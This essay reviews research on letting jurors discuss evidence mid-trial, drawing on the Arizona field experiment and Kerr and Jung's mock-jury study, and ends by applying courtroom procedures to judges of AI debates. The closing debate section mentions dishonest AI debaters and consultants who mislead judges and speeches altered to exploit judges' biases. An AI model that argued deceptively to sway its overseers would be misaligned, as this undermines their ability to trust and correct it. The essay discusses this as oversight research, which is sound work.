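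These silent juries make any effect of discussion harder to detect. Suppose that talking during the trial changed the verdict in 10 of every 100 juries that talked. Only 58 of the 84 juries did, so the experiment would show a difference of about 7 in 100 between the groups. Leaving out the silent juries would not fix this, because the juries that talked tended to have longer and more complex trials. Comparing them with all the juries in the other group would partly measure differences between the cases.

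Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found that 14 per cent of jurors who had been told not to discuss the case did so with other jurors, and another 14 per cent talked to family or friends. These violations would dilute the effect further.

Among jurors who were allowed to discuss the evidence, 11 per cent talked to family or friends, only slightly fewer than among jurors under the traditional rule. But 31 per cent said they had talked informally with other jurors, more than twice the share under the traditional rule. Some of these conversations may have been harmless remarks made while one juror was in the bathroom. Supporters had expected the rule to reduce side conversations between jurors, but it seems to have increased them.

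### When jurors said they took a side

The questionnaire asked jurors when they had started leaning towards one side, whether they had changed direction at any stage, and when they had made up their minds. These are their answers about when they started leaning:

| Stage at which jurors began to lean | Discussion allowed | Discussion forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statements | 9.7% | 8.7% |
| Plaintiff's evidence | 22.8% | 24.8% |
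| Defendant's evidence | 18.5% | 18.9% |
| Closing arguments | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Judge's final instructions | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Discussions during the trial | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Deliberation | 20.9% | 22.7% |

Almost the same share of jurors, about a third, said they began leaning during the opening statements or the plaintiff's evidence, before the defendant had called a witness, whether or not they were allowed to discuss the evidence during the trial. Both groups also reported changing their minds equally often. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found no clear evidence that discussion made jurors decide earlier.

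Fewer than one in ten jurors in Arizona reported leaning towards a verdict during or just after the opening statements. Trial lawyers often claim that jurors decide much sooner than these jurors reported, and *A Jury of One* quotes two jury consultants, Don Vinson and David Davis, who believed that "the vast majority" of jurors lean towards a verdict that early.

Jurors may have started leaning before they noticed. Like those who answered Heuer and Penrod's questionnaires, they may also have forgotten when they decided or been reluctant to admit it. The comparison would still be fair if both groups made these errors equally often, but jurors who had taken a side aloud during a recess might remember it better than those who had kept their opinions to themselves.

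One row of the table suggests the answers were not very precise. Nearly 6 per cent of jurors who had been forbidden to discuss the case said they began leaning during discussions with other jurors. They may have broken the rule, or taken the question to refer to the early part of deliberation.

### Late opinions and the recency effect

Diamond and colleagues describe the experiment's findings as "consistent with recency effects". They don't say which findings they mean, but the most likely one is that jurors reported leaning towards a side late in the trial. Opponents of the rule had feared that the plaintiff would win jurors over before the defence could answer, but most jurors said they began leaning later than that. More than a fifth said they had no leaning until they deliberated.

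Jurors who form their opinions late aren't necessarily showing a recency effect, because they may be weighing all the evidence equally. To test whether the side that goes last has extra influence, researchers would have to change the order of the evidence, as Miller and Campbell did, and no court would let them do that in a real trial. It's also unclear which side a recency effect would help in Arizona, where the defendant's witnesses testify after the plaintiff's but the plaintiff's lawyer normally makes the last closing argument.

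The team examined the timing more closely in *The Timing of Opinion Formation by Jurors in Civil Cases* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2000), using answers from 1,385 jurors in 172 trials. Jurors who voted for the defendant started leaning toward a side, and made up their minds, earlier than those who voted for the plaintiff. This is the opposite of what one would expect if early opinions mostly helped the plaintiff, who presents first.

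The burden of proof is a sensible explanation. If the former employee turns out to be unreliable and the customer can't show that the staff knew about the leak, a juror can lean towards the shop before it calls a witness. This is unlikely to be unfair to the shop, because its own evidence will probably support her view. A juror who finds the customer convincing has more reason to wait for the shop's answer. An early decision for the defendant may therefore do less harm than one for the plaintiff, although the juror could still undervalue the plaintiff's rebuttal and closing argument.

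Jurors with more education began leaning toward one side earlier, but they changed their minds more often and did not reach a final decision any sooner. So an early leaning is a poor measure of early commitment unless researchers also know whether the juror later revised it. Jurors decided earlier in simple cases. When the evidence was evenly balanced, they took longer and relied more on each other to reach a conclusion. These patterns come from comparing different jurors and different cases, so they don't test the effect of the discussion rule.

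### Agreement with the trial judge

The researchers compared each jury's verdict with the trial judge's view of the case. Discussion should have made the two differ more often if it misled juries, and less often if it helped them understand the evidence. Each judge rated on a seven-point scale how strongly the evidence favoured one side. Juries found for the side the judge thought stronger in 82 per cent of trials with discussion and 86 per cent of trials without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

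This result rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one. With samples of this size, the true effect of allowing discussion could plausibly be anywhere from a 15-point fall in agreement to a 7-point rise. The silent juries add to the uncertainty, because an effect in that range across all the juries would mean a larger effect on those that talked.

### More split verdicts

The groups differed most clearly in how often their juries were unanimous. Arizona requires only three-quarters of a civil jury to agree, so a jury of eight can return a verdict with two members dissenting. Of the juries that discussed the evidence during the trial, 29 per cent were unanimous, compared with 38 per cent of those that were allowed to discuss it but did not, and 49 per cent of those forbidden to.

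Counting all the juries allowed to talk, whether or not they did, preserves the random assignment. About 32 per cent of them were unanimous, 17 percentage points fewer than among juries under the traditional rule. A gap that large would seldom arise by chance alone. But if talking had caused all of it, the 26 juries that stayed silent should have been unanimous at least as often as those under the traditional rule, since the silent juries tended to have simpler trials. They were unanimous less often, although with so few juries that could easily be a fluke.

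Juries that discussed the evidence during the trial reported slightly more conflict, averaging 2.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.9 for juries that did not. When Hannaford-Agor and colleagues controlled for the complexity of the case, the balance of the evidence, whether one or two jurors dominated, and whether the jury considered everyone's views, discussion no longer had a significant effect on conflict. They suspected that the difference came from the cases or the jurors.

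The split verdicts count against MacCoun's warning, because juries that had adopted a shared bias should have agreed more often. They also count against the supporters' hope that discussion would help jurors agree. They fit the idea of public commitment, since a juror who has defended the shop in front of seven people all week may be less willing to join the majority. But jurors in both groups reported changing their minds equally often, which suggests that discussion had not fixed their opinions. A dissenting juror may also have held out because they understood the case well.

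Hannaford, Hans and Munsterman (2000), in *Permitting Jury Discussions During Trial*, report that allowing discussion also affected jurors' certainty about their preferences when deliberation began. The article's abstract does not specify whether jurors became more certain, which would support the fear that talk hardens opinions, or less certain, which would suggest that they had learned from hearing others disagree.

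The effect on unanimity matters more outside Arizona. At least 20 states required unanimous verdicts in civil cases at the time, and almost all states required them in serious criminal cases. A jury with two firm dissenters can reach a verdict in Arizona, but under a unanimity rule it would have to keep deliberating and might never reach one. The researchers could not tell whether jurors under such a rule would have argued more or listened to each other better.

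### Whether jurors understood more

Of the jurors who had discussed the evidence, 79 per cent said in questionnaires that the discussions helped them understand it, and 85 per cent said their jury had remembered it accurately. But jurors in the experiment's two groups did not differ in how well they said they had understood the evidence and the law. The researchers did not test the jurors, so they could not tell whether the discussions had improved understanding without jurors noticing, or whether the juries' memory was as accurate as jurors thought.

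Jurors also rated how much the discussions had helped them decide who should win, and the average was 4.7 on a seven-point scale. The judge had told them not to discuss that question. The rating doesn't show whether they followed the instruction, because even permitted talk about a witness can affect a juror's view of the outcome.

### What participants thought of the rule

Judges and the 471 jurors who had taken part in at least one discussion liked the rule more than lawyers and litigants did.

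| | Judges | Jurors | Lawyers | Litigants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support discussion | 73% | 77% | 51% | 47% |
| Think it improves understanding | 78% | 81% | 51% | 61% |
| Think it encourages premature decisions | a minority | a minority | 55% | 52% |

Plaintiffs' and defendants' lawyers held similar views, which is surprising if discussion helps whichever side goes first. Views differed more by courtroom experience, and about two-thirds of the lawyers who had tried more than 100 jury cases opposed the rule. These lawyers knew the most about juries, but nearly all of their experience must have come from trials in which jurors were forbidden to discuss the case before deliberations.

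Hans, Hannaford and Munsterman (1999), in *The Arizona Jury Reform Permitting Civil Jury Trial Discussions*, found that experience with the rule appeared to increase support for it. The evidence is better for litigants than for jurors. Litigants whose trials the researchers had randomly assigned to allow discussion were more likely to support the rule than those in the other group. Jurors who took part in discussions also favoured it more than those who stayed silent, but people who disliked the idea may have chosen not to talk.

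Colorado began its own pilot in 1998. According to *Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado*, the state's district judges now routinely allow jurors in civil trials to discuss the evidence before they deliberate.

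## A mock-jury experiment on discussion, and why it disagrees with the field studies

The Arizona experiment found no clear sign that discussion made jurors decide earlier or moved their verdicts away from the trial judge's view. In 2018 the psychologists Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung reported a mock-jury experiment in which discussion changed verdicts a great deal. Juries that talked halfway through the trial gave more weight to the evidence that came afterwards, whereas opponents of the Arizona rule had feared that discussion would favour what jurors heard first.

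### One discussion at the midpoint

According to JD Supra, the mock jurors heard an age-discrimination lawsuit with expert evidence that included complex statistics. Some juries briefly discussed the evidence between the plaintiff's case and the defendant's, while others could not discuss it until they deliberated. Kerr and Jung also varied how strong the evidence was.

They used only trials in which the two sides were evenly matched, as they explain in a passage quoted in Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*. A very strong defence case therefore presumably followed a strong plaintiff's case, and a very weak one followed a weak plaintiff's case. The evidence as a whole then favours neither side, but the order in which jurors hear it can still matter:

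| | Both cases strong | Both cases weak |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors give extra weight to the plaintiff's case, before the discussion | Helps the plaintiff | Helps the defendant |
| Jurors give extra weight to the defendant's case, after the discussion | Helps the defendant | Helps the plaintiff |

The strength of the defence case made a significant difference to verdicts only among juries that had discussed the evidence before deliberating. Those juries were much more likely to find for the plaintiff when the defence case was very weak than when it was very strong.

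Overall, the rate of verdicts for the plaintiff differed by 26.5 percentage points between juries that could discuss the evidence and juries that couldn't. Discussion helped whichever side gained from closer attention to the later evidence, so Kerr and Jung reject reading the figure as an advantage for one party. Palo Alto University quotes them as calling the effect significant and strong, but does not give the number of juries, so readers can't tell how far the true figure might be from 26.5.

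### Why the later evidence counted for more

Kerr and Jung favor the explanation that jurors treated the plaintiff's evidence as "already covered" once they had discussed it, and so concentrated on the defendant's evidence when they deliberated. In the garden-centre case, jurors might discuss the complaints about the tap during the break and agree on what the former employee had said. Two days later, they would spend most of their deliberation on the manager and the warning cone, even if the complaints mattered just as much.

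Forgetting explained the recency effect in older experiments, but it is a poor explanation here. *Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado* reports that discussion had no significant effect on how well jurors remembered the evidence. Jurors remembered the plaintiff's witnesses slightly better than the defendant's. They seem to have remembered the early evidence but made less use of it.

Attention is a more serious rival explanation. Jurors who had discussed the case said they paid closer attention to the trial afterwards, though not to the part before the break. Listening more carefully may have led them to give the defence's case more weight, even if none of them considered the plaintiff's evidence settled. Kerr and Jung also suggest that a juror who hears others agree with her view of the early evidence might grow more confident in it and see no need to return to that evidence.

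These explanations call for different remedies. If jurors neglect the early evidence when they deliberate, a judge could ask them to go back over it. If they listen harder after a discussion, more frequent discussions might even out their attention. The evidence for the bias comes from comparing final verdicts, which can't show whether the bias arose while jurors listened to the defence or later in the jury room. Asking jurors which way they leaned just before and just after the break would show whether the discussion itself moved them, but the question might also influence their verdicts.

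These juries showed the opposite fault to early commitment, but they may still have settled some questions early. If a jury agrees on Tuesday what the former employee's testimony means and never reopens the question, it has fixed part of its story before hearing the manager. It hasn't reached a verdict, but it may fail to reconsider the earlier testimony in light of the manager's.

The experiment also gave little support to the idea that discussion helps jurors understand the evidence. Jurors who had discussed the case found it no easier to follow overall, and they rated their understanding of the statistics lower than jurors who had not discussed it. Kerr and Jung concluded that talking had increased their confusion. But a juror who discovers that others read the numbers differently may lower her rating without understanding any less. According to *Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado*,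 real Arizona jurors in a separate study by Diamond and colleagues found expert testimony easier to understand when they could discuss it, but that finding also relied on jurors' own reports.

### How the field studies could have missed the bias

Kerr and Jung think their result and the field results can both be right. Strong evidence often comes early for the plaintiff and late for the defendant, but the order can be reversed. A witness for the plaintiff may collapse under cross-examination on the first day, or the defendant's own expert may concede the main point on the last day. If the timing of strong evidence has little connection with the side it favours, the biases in different trials will cancel out.

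Suppose a court hears 200 evenly matched trials. In half of them the late evidence favours the defendant, and in the other half it favours the plaintiff. Without discussion, plaintiffs win 50 of each hundred. If discussion moves the win rate by 25 points towards the side with the better late evidence, plaintiffs win 25 of the first hundred and 75 of the second. Plaintiffs win 100 trials in total with or without discussion, even though discussion has changed at least 50 verdicts. A researcher who counted only plaintiffs' wins would therefore conclude that discussion favours neither side.

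The idea that discussion's effects cancel out does less to explain why Hannaford and colleagues found similar judge-jury agreement with and without discussion. If discussion sometimes helps a plaintiff who should lose and sometimes a defendant who should lose, both mistakes should make juries agree with judges less often.

Juries under the traditional rule agreed with the judge in 86 per cent of trials. If discussion changed 26.5 verdicts in every hundred without regard to the merits, about 23 of those would otherwise have matched the judge's view and about 4 would not. Agreement with the judge would then fall by about 19 points, more than the largest plausible fall in the Arizona results, which is 15 points. But only 58 of the 84 juries allowed to discuss the case did so. If the permission had no effect on the juries that didn't, the expected fall is about 13 points, which the Arizona results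 can't rule out.

The bias is even harder to find in real trials because many of them are not close. Kerr and Jung chose evenly matched evidence because a procedure can then change the verdict. When one side is clearly stronger, the jury would reach the same verdict whether or not jurors discussed the case before deliberating. If four in ten real trials were close enough for discussion to matter, and the effect always helped the same side, a 26.5-point shift in those trials would average out at about 11 points across all of them. Including juries that were allowed to discuss the case but didn't reduces the average to about 7 points. Researchers would need roughly 700 trials in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small, and the Arizona experiment had 161 in total.

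The timing of the break matters too. Kerr and Jung's juries had one discussion, between the plaintiff's evidence and the defendant's, so everything they had "covered" came from the plaintiff's case. Real jurors can talk during recesses throughout the trial. If the garden-centre jurors also discuss the manager's testimony over lunch, they have covered the warning cone as well, and the plaintiff's evidence is no longer at a special disadvantage. Kerr and Jung expected less bias if the last discussion came near the start or the end of the trial, and thought that regular, frequent discussions might reduce it.

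Another difference could make the bias worse in a real court. The mock jurors' discussion was brief, and Kerr and Jung point out that a short talk makes it harder to believe that the jury has covered everything. Real jurors who had discussed the plaintiff's witnesses over several lunch breaks would have more reason to think they had covered that evidence and could move on.

Leaving out opening statements and cross-examination would not explain why the juries that went on to hear a strong defence leaned towards the defence. Both give jurors some of the defence's story before a midpoint break. Without them, jurors would have little to discuss except the plaintiff's side, so the plaintiff's story should take hold more easily. Closing arguments may matter more, because the plaintiff's lawyer can take jurors back through the early evidence just before they deliberate. A full closing argument on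 each side might remove some of the bias.

Arizona's instruction to reserve judgment may not keep jurors from treating evidence as less important once they have discussed it, either. The instruction is aimed at jurors who announce who should win. A jury could obey it, agree on what each witness had said without mentioning the outcome, and then reasonably consider the subject closed. Kerr and Jung suggested warning jurors about this tendency, but they were not optimistic, since research on similar cautionary instructions had been discouraging.

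The use of mock jurors is a less likely source of the disagreement. Kerr and Jung argue that making a simulation more realistic, with more representative jurors, a live trial or real consequences, seldom changes the findings. JD Supra describes their mock trial as live, but it probably wasn't, since Kerr and Jung list a live trial among the possible improvements. Their argument addresses the complaint that mock jurors don't behave like real ones, but not the timing of the discussion, which they acknowledge could change the result.

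Finally, field researchers mostly asked participants about a different bias, deciding too early. *Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado* reports that in the state's pilot of 53 civil trials, 14 per cent of jurors thought discussion had encouraged them to make up their minds before hearing all the evidence, and 62 per cent disagreed. Kerr and Jung's jurors could truthfully have given the same answers, because a juror can wait until the end to decide and still rely mainly on what she heard last.

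### How much forty verdicts can rule out

The other field evidence on verdicts comes from Diamond and colleagues, who videotaped fifty Arizona civil juries, some of which were forbidden to discuss the case before deliberating. In their comparison, plaintiffs won 64 per cent of the 28 trials with discussion and 67 per cent of the 12 without it. The average awards were $31,912 and $38,174, respectively. The similar win rates are not enough to conclude that discussion makes no difference.

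Twelve trials is a very small sample, however. Plaintiffs won eight of them, or 67 per cent, and one different verdict would have changed that figure to 58 or 75 per cent.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the results reasonably well. It starts with the standard error, which measures how far a percentage is likely to stray by chance. For a proportion p in n trials, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n:

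- With discussion: √(0.64 × 0.36 / 28) = 0.09, or about 9 points.
- Without discussion: √(0.67 × 0.33 / 12) = 0.136, or about 14 points.

The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 16 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 32 points either way. The observed difference was about 2 points in the defendants' favour, so discussion could have lowered the plaintiffs' win rate by as much as 34 points or raised it by as much as 30. This method is rough with so few trials, but the result would still be imprecise with a more exact one.

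That range includes a shift of 26.5 points in either direction. If discussion had changed the win rate by that much, a comparison of this size would have failed to reach statistical significance about six times in ten. Taping more of the juries that could talk would not have solved the problem, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 12 that could not. Even with thousands of discussing juries, the margin of error would still have been about 27 points.

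Diamond and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses of a sample of fifty cases. Their verdict totals neither support nor contradict Kerr and Jung's findings.

### What each side can claim

Supporters of discussion have good evidence that the feared advantage for the plaintiff has not appeared. Jurors in the Arizona experiment reported that they began leaning towards one side at about the same stage whether or not they were allowed to discuss the case. Kerr and Jung, who had far more control over the evidence, found no general bias towards the side that went first. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues therefore had reason to write that discussion "does not appear to lead to prejudgment or prejudice", at least if prejudice means favouring the plaintiff. The field results are too imprecise to support the broader claim that discussion leaves verdicts unchanged.

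Kerr and Jung's experiment supports the claim that discussion can bias a verdict, and that a procedure can look neutral on average while changing the result in many individual trials. Biases that favor plaintiffs in some trials and defendants in others can cancel out in the average, but they are still unfair to the people who lose because of them. However, the experiment tested only one kind of discussion at one point in one lawsuit, so the 26.5 points should not be taken as an estimate of what happens in Arizona.

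They went further and called the traditional ban the safest option until more research was done, arguing that unbiased verdicts matter more than what jurors like. Their priorities are sensible, but they treated silence as the neutral choice. Several experiments on the order of evidence found that mock jurors who haven't discussed the case can also give extra weight to what they hear last, and some real jurors talk about the case when the judge has forbidden it. A court with a working discussion rule has a reason to watch for the bias, and perhaps to avoid a single long discussion just before the defence begins, but it doesn't yet have strong evidence for abolishing the rule.

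Courts do not seem to have reacted much. *Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado*, by a trial judge, surveyed the state's district judges, and 20 of the 31 who replied said they allowed discussion always or most of the time. Judges who refused it worried that it would favor the plaintiff, and the lawyers who answered a separate survey expected that too. Nearly all of this small group of lawyers were unaware of research suggesting that discussion might help the defendant instead. The judge who ran the survey knew of Kerr and Jung's experiment and still recommended that other states adopt the practice.

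No replication of the experiment appears to have been published by 2026. Kerr's *Vita* (2024) lists no follow-up on juror discussion. The year before the experiment appeared, he published a chapter of advice on jury research subtitled "A Swan Song".

A new experiment could keep the evenly matched cases but compare a single midpoint break with regular recesses, and include full closing arguments. The archived field data from Arizona may also help, because the questionnaires record how important jurors thought particular witnesses were. If researchers could establish when those witnesses testified, they could check whether verdicts followed the later ones more closely in trials with discussion. This would test for the bias Kerr and Jung found, regardless of which party it helped.

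## Tests of courtroom procedures in AI debate

The debate judge, the person or model that decides an AI debate, has much the same task as a juror. Researchers have tested procedures similar to several used in courtrooms on debate judges, mostly for reasons other than preventing early commitment. Unlike jury researchers, they can use questions with known answers and count how often the debate judge is right. A procedure that keeps a debate judge from settling on a wrong answer too soon should raise accuracy, though accuracy doesn't show when the judge decided.

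Most of these debates are written, which changes what the procedures can do. A debate judge can usually reread earlier speeches, whereas a juror hears testimony once. When the judge is a model, it often receives the whole transcript at once and gives a single verdict, so it can't announce a decision halfway through. The early speeches may still influence it too much.

### Criteria before the speeches

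A rubric is the debate counterpart of a substantive preliminary instruction. It lists criteria that the debate judge reads before the first speech. If two AI systems argued over the garden-centre case, the rubric might state that the answer depends on what the staff knew about the water and what they did about it. Mock jurors who heard the elements of a claim first were better at matching evidence to them. A human debate judge could use a rubric in the same way, though she could also misuse it by ticking off every item during the opening speech.

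The mechanism is less certain for a model than for a juror. Language models process text from left to right, so criteria placed before the speeches can affect how the model processes each speech, while criteria placed afterwards can only affect how it uses the speeches. This difference alone doesn't show whether putting the criteria first would make the verdict more accurate.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had AI systems debate questions about science-fiction stories that the debate judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. The researchers told debate judges to trust only verified quotations, but AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway.

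Examples worked better. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points when the researchers put up to four earlier debates, with their correct answers, at the start of its instructions, but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did not benefit. A strong model can apparently learn from material it reads before a debate, but the researchers compared these examples with no examples, not with the same examples placed after the speeches.

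*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rubric that asks debate judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. The paper does not test it. In the experiment, 369 participants each read one AI debate about a detective story and named the culprit. Among participants who explained their choice, 77 per cent of those who focused on physical evidence were right, compared with 46 per cent of the others. The rubric could direct judges to the physical evidence, but it might not make them more accurate. Participants wrote their explanations after choosing, and the experiment used only four stories, in which the physical evidence may have happened to point to the culprit.

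A rubric could also warn people about bias. In most of these debates, the researchers had altered one side's speeches to exploit a bias, such as by padding them or adding jargon. People who could identify the altered side afterwards had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, while those who could not had chosen it 63 per cent of the time. The researchers deliberately mentioned bias only after the verdict, and an earlier warning might help more people notice the alterations. In the jury research, however, most of Carlson and Russo's participants distorted the evidence even after watching a video that warned them against hasty conclusions.

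### A record of claims

The equivalent of jurors' notes in AI debate is a claim-by-claim record that the judge fills in as she reads. For each claim, she might list the evidence, the other side's answer, and whether she has checked it. Notes helped mock jurors remember the trial, but memory matters less when the transcript stays on the screen. The record would instead have to help the judge notice arguments she would otherwise miss.

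Debate judges sometimes miss arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates about similar stories between human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates. In 38 per cent of the debates they got wrong, they had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. Khan and colleagues examined mistakes that people made in judging AI debates and found that inattention contributed to 25 per cent of them.

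Michael and colleagues gave their debate judges one aid that resembles notes, a panel beside the transcript that listed both debaters' quotations in the order they appeared in the story. Pennington and Hastie found that jurors favour the side whose evidence they hear in story order, so putting both sides' quotations into one sequence might remove an unfair advantage. But every debate judge had the panel, so nobody knows whether it helped.

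In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved coding or logic problems, another agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic made the verdicts more accurate in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, it tended to summarise them as testimony, and it checked the solution much less often than it did without a critic.

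A running summary could therefore be the wrong kind of notes for a model, because the model can write one without checking anything. A record with a space for the result of each check looks more promising. But in the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the debate judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the lack of checking may not have caused the failure.

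Writing more does not always produce better judgments, either. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on debates that people had judged. Training it to give only the correct answer raised its accuracy, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning lowered it. None of these experiments compared debate judges who kept a record with judges who did not.

### Debate judges who ask questions

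A debate judge who can question the debaters has more freedom than a juror, because no trial judge screens her questions. In principle, she can ask the debaters about the point her decision depends on.

In Michael and colleagues' debate experiment, judges could write questions and comments to the debaters after each round. Earlier experiments had found that debate did not help people answer questions about the same stories, but Michael and colleagues got a better result. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they attributed the improvement partly to the judges' questions, and partly to longer debates and to judges who could not see the story at all. They had no comparison group of judges who couldn't ask questions, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from the effects of the other two differences.

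Khan and colleagues compared people who could intervene after each round of a debate with people who read a finished debate, and were surprised to find the two groups exactly as accurate. They also tested model judges on 400 questions about the stories, and adding questions to the debates lowered every model's accuracy. However, GPT-4-Turbo had asked all the added questions, so the other models were reading answers to questions they had not asked.

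These models are now several generations old, but the only newer result is similar. In preliminary tests with Qwen3.5-122B, Elasky and colleagues found that letting the debate judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy, and they left the questions out of their main experiment.

Questions from a debate judge may add little because an opponent already asks the awkward ones, just as a juror has less to ask after a good cross-examination. Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. In 74 per cent of the consultancies where people made mistakes, they had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In debates, the other side could supply that evidence, and only 5 per cent of the mistakes involved an honest debater who failed to address the judge's questions.

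Asking a question can also reveal which answer a debate judge favors, as opponents of juror questions feared. Khan and colleagues used Michael's transcripts to train a model, but first removed each debate judge's last message, because judges had often written there which answer they were leaning towards. Michael's debate judges had to state a probability for each answer after every round, and both debaters could see these probabilities. A debater who knows which way the debate judge leans can try to correct a hasty opinion or reinforce it. Qiao and Lagnado found that repeated ratings can change a final judgment even when nobody else sees them, so experiments on the effect of questions should not require ratings.

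### Panels and votes

The closest counterpart of mid-trial discussion would be a panel of debate judges who talk between rounds. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the panels talked only after the debate had ended, which is more like ordinary jury deliberation. The results show whether several debate judges can correct one who has settled on the wrong answer, but not whether discussion halfway through would make judges neglect the earlier speeches, as Kerr and Jung's mock jurors seem to have done.

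The study involved 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both, and chose again.

Votes weighted by each person's confidence did best and were correct 45.8 per cent of the time before the debate and 65.3 per cent after it. Simple majority votes were correct 43.1 per cent of the time before and 62.5 per cent after. The researchers calculated both by combining individual judgments they had already collected, so the panels never met. Most of the improvement came from the debate, since individuals in the same data were right about 61 per cent of the time after reading it and weighted voting added only about 4 points.

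Khan and colleagues got more from pooling judges' votes. Weighting the votes by confidence raised human accuracy in debates from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent. The accuracy of the individual judges can explain much of the difference. If three judges err independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.66 for p = 0.61 and 0.96 for p = 0.88. Voting therefore removes most of the mistakes of good judges but few of the mistakes of poor ones, and fewer still if they all make the same mistake.

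Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy in Carro's human panels. In each panel, two to four people discussed the debate with a neutral coordinator for up to ten minutes. They were right 63.0 per cent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement from voting among models. They gave some debate judges a correct belief and others a false one, then had panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 vote or deliberate. In three-member panels, the accuracy of weighted votes rose only from 52.5 to 55.3 per cent after the debate, and larger panels did no better. Khan and colleagues, however, gained about 4 points by taking the majority of three judgments from GPT-4-Turbo, which suggests that repeated votes can help when a model's mistakes vary between attempts.

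When identical models deliberated in panels of three, 25 per cent of debate judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8 per cent of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54 per cent of the minority gave way, and accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent.

In panels of identical models, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones. In varied panels, mistaken minorities gave way more often:

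| Panel, with no consensus required | Correct minority gave way | Mistaken minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The varied panels used five models and also gave each member a different persona, so either difference could explain why they did better. With seven members, their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent during deliberation. The evidence for this reversal is much stronger for panels of seven than for panels of three. The researchers had also told the models to answer from the belief they were given but to revise it for good reasons, which may partly explain why the models kept to those beliefs.

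Speaking in turn can also produce conformity. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models assign blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 answered simultaneously, they agreed in the first round on 66 per cent of the dilemmas. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 could see its verdict, they agreed in the first round on nearly 90 per cent. When the order was reversed, they agreed on about 40 per cent.

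GPT-4.1 readily followed another model's verdict if it saw that verdict first, but after giving its own verdict in the simultaneous debates, it changed it in at most about 3 per cent of the dilemmas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed almost no tendency to copy verdicts given earlier in the same round. These dilemmas have no agreed right answer, and the models were debating each other, not judging a debate. Still, a panel can easily avoid the risk of copying by collecting every member's verdict before any of them sees another's.

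### The same debate in both orders

An AI debate can easily be judged twice, with the speeches in the opposite order the second time. The second debate judge can be a new session of the same model, which has no memory of the first verdict. Courts cannot rerun a trial with the defendant going first in front of jurors who know nothing of the original. Debate judges may still lean toward one side early, but switching the order prevents the same side from benefiting every time.

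The earlier table of scores for the garden-centre case shows how this could work. The undistorted scores added up to −1. The juror who distorted them reached +1.5 in one order and −3.5 in the other, which also average −1, though real distortions may not cancel out so exactly. Two plain verdicts would have shown only that the order mattered, so it would be better to ask each debate judge for a probability.

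Khan and colleagues ran every model judgment in both speaking orders, and Carro and colleagues prepared each debate in both orders. They wanted to keep order from skewing their results, and did not test whether combining the two verdicts makes the decision more accurate. In both experiments, debaters wrote their speeches for each round without seeing the other side's speech for that round, so the researchers could swap the two. In Liu's debates, the sides took turns and answered each other. Reversing the order would require new speeches, because otherwise a reply would come before the claim it answers.

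Khan and colleagues also found that a model could reverse its verdict when the order was swapped and remain more than 98 per cent confident, so the other order needs checking even when the model's confidence is high.

Swapping the speaking order won't make poor debate judges accurate. In Liu's experiment, people were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. If two people with those chances of being right judged independently, one for each order, they would disagree about 52 per cent of the time. When they agreed, they would be right only about 54 per cent of the time. Each story kept the same speaking order throughout the experiment, so differences between the stories may explain part of the gap. Showing the same debates in both orders would settle whether they do.

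### No verdict until the last speech

A trial already postpones the formal verdict until the end, but nobody can make a juror attend to every witness. Software can come a little closer to this, as in an experiment by Liu and colleagues. Participants had to spend a minimum time on each speech and mark it as read before they could open the next one, and they could choose a culprit only after the last speech. Everybody followed this procedure, so the experiment can't show whether it improved their verdicts.

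Results from Michael and colleagues suggest that making judges hear more of a debate before they decide might help. Their judges could stop whenever they liked, but lost a small part of their score for each extra round. In 25 per cent of the debates they judged wrongly, they stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8 per cent, they stopped immediately after switching to a new answer. Michael and colleagues proposed requiring an extra round in both situations but did not test this.

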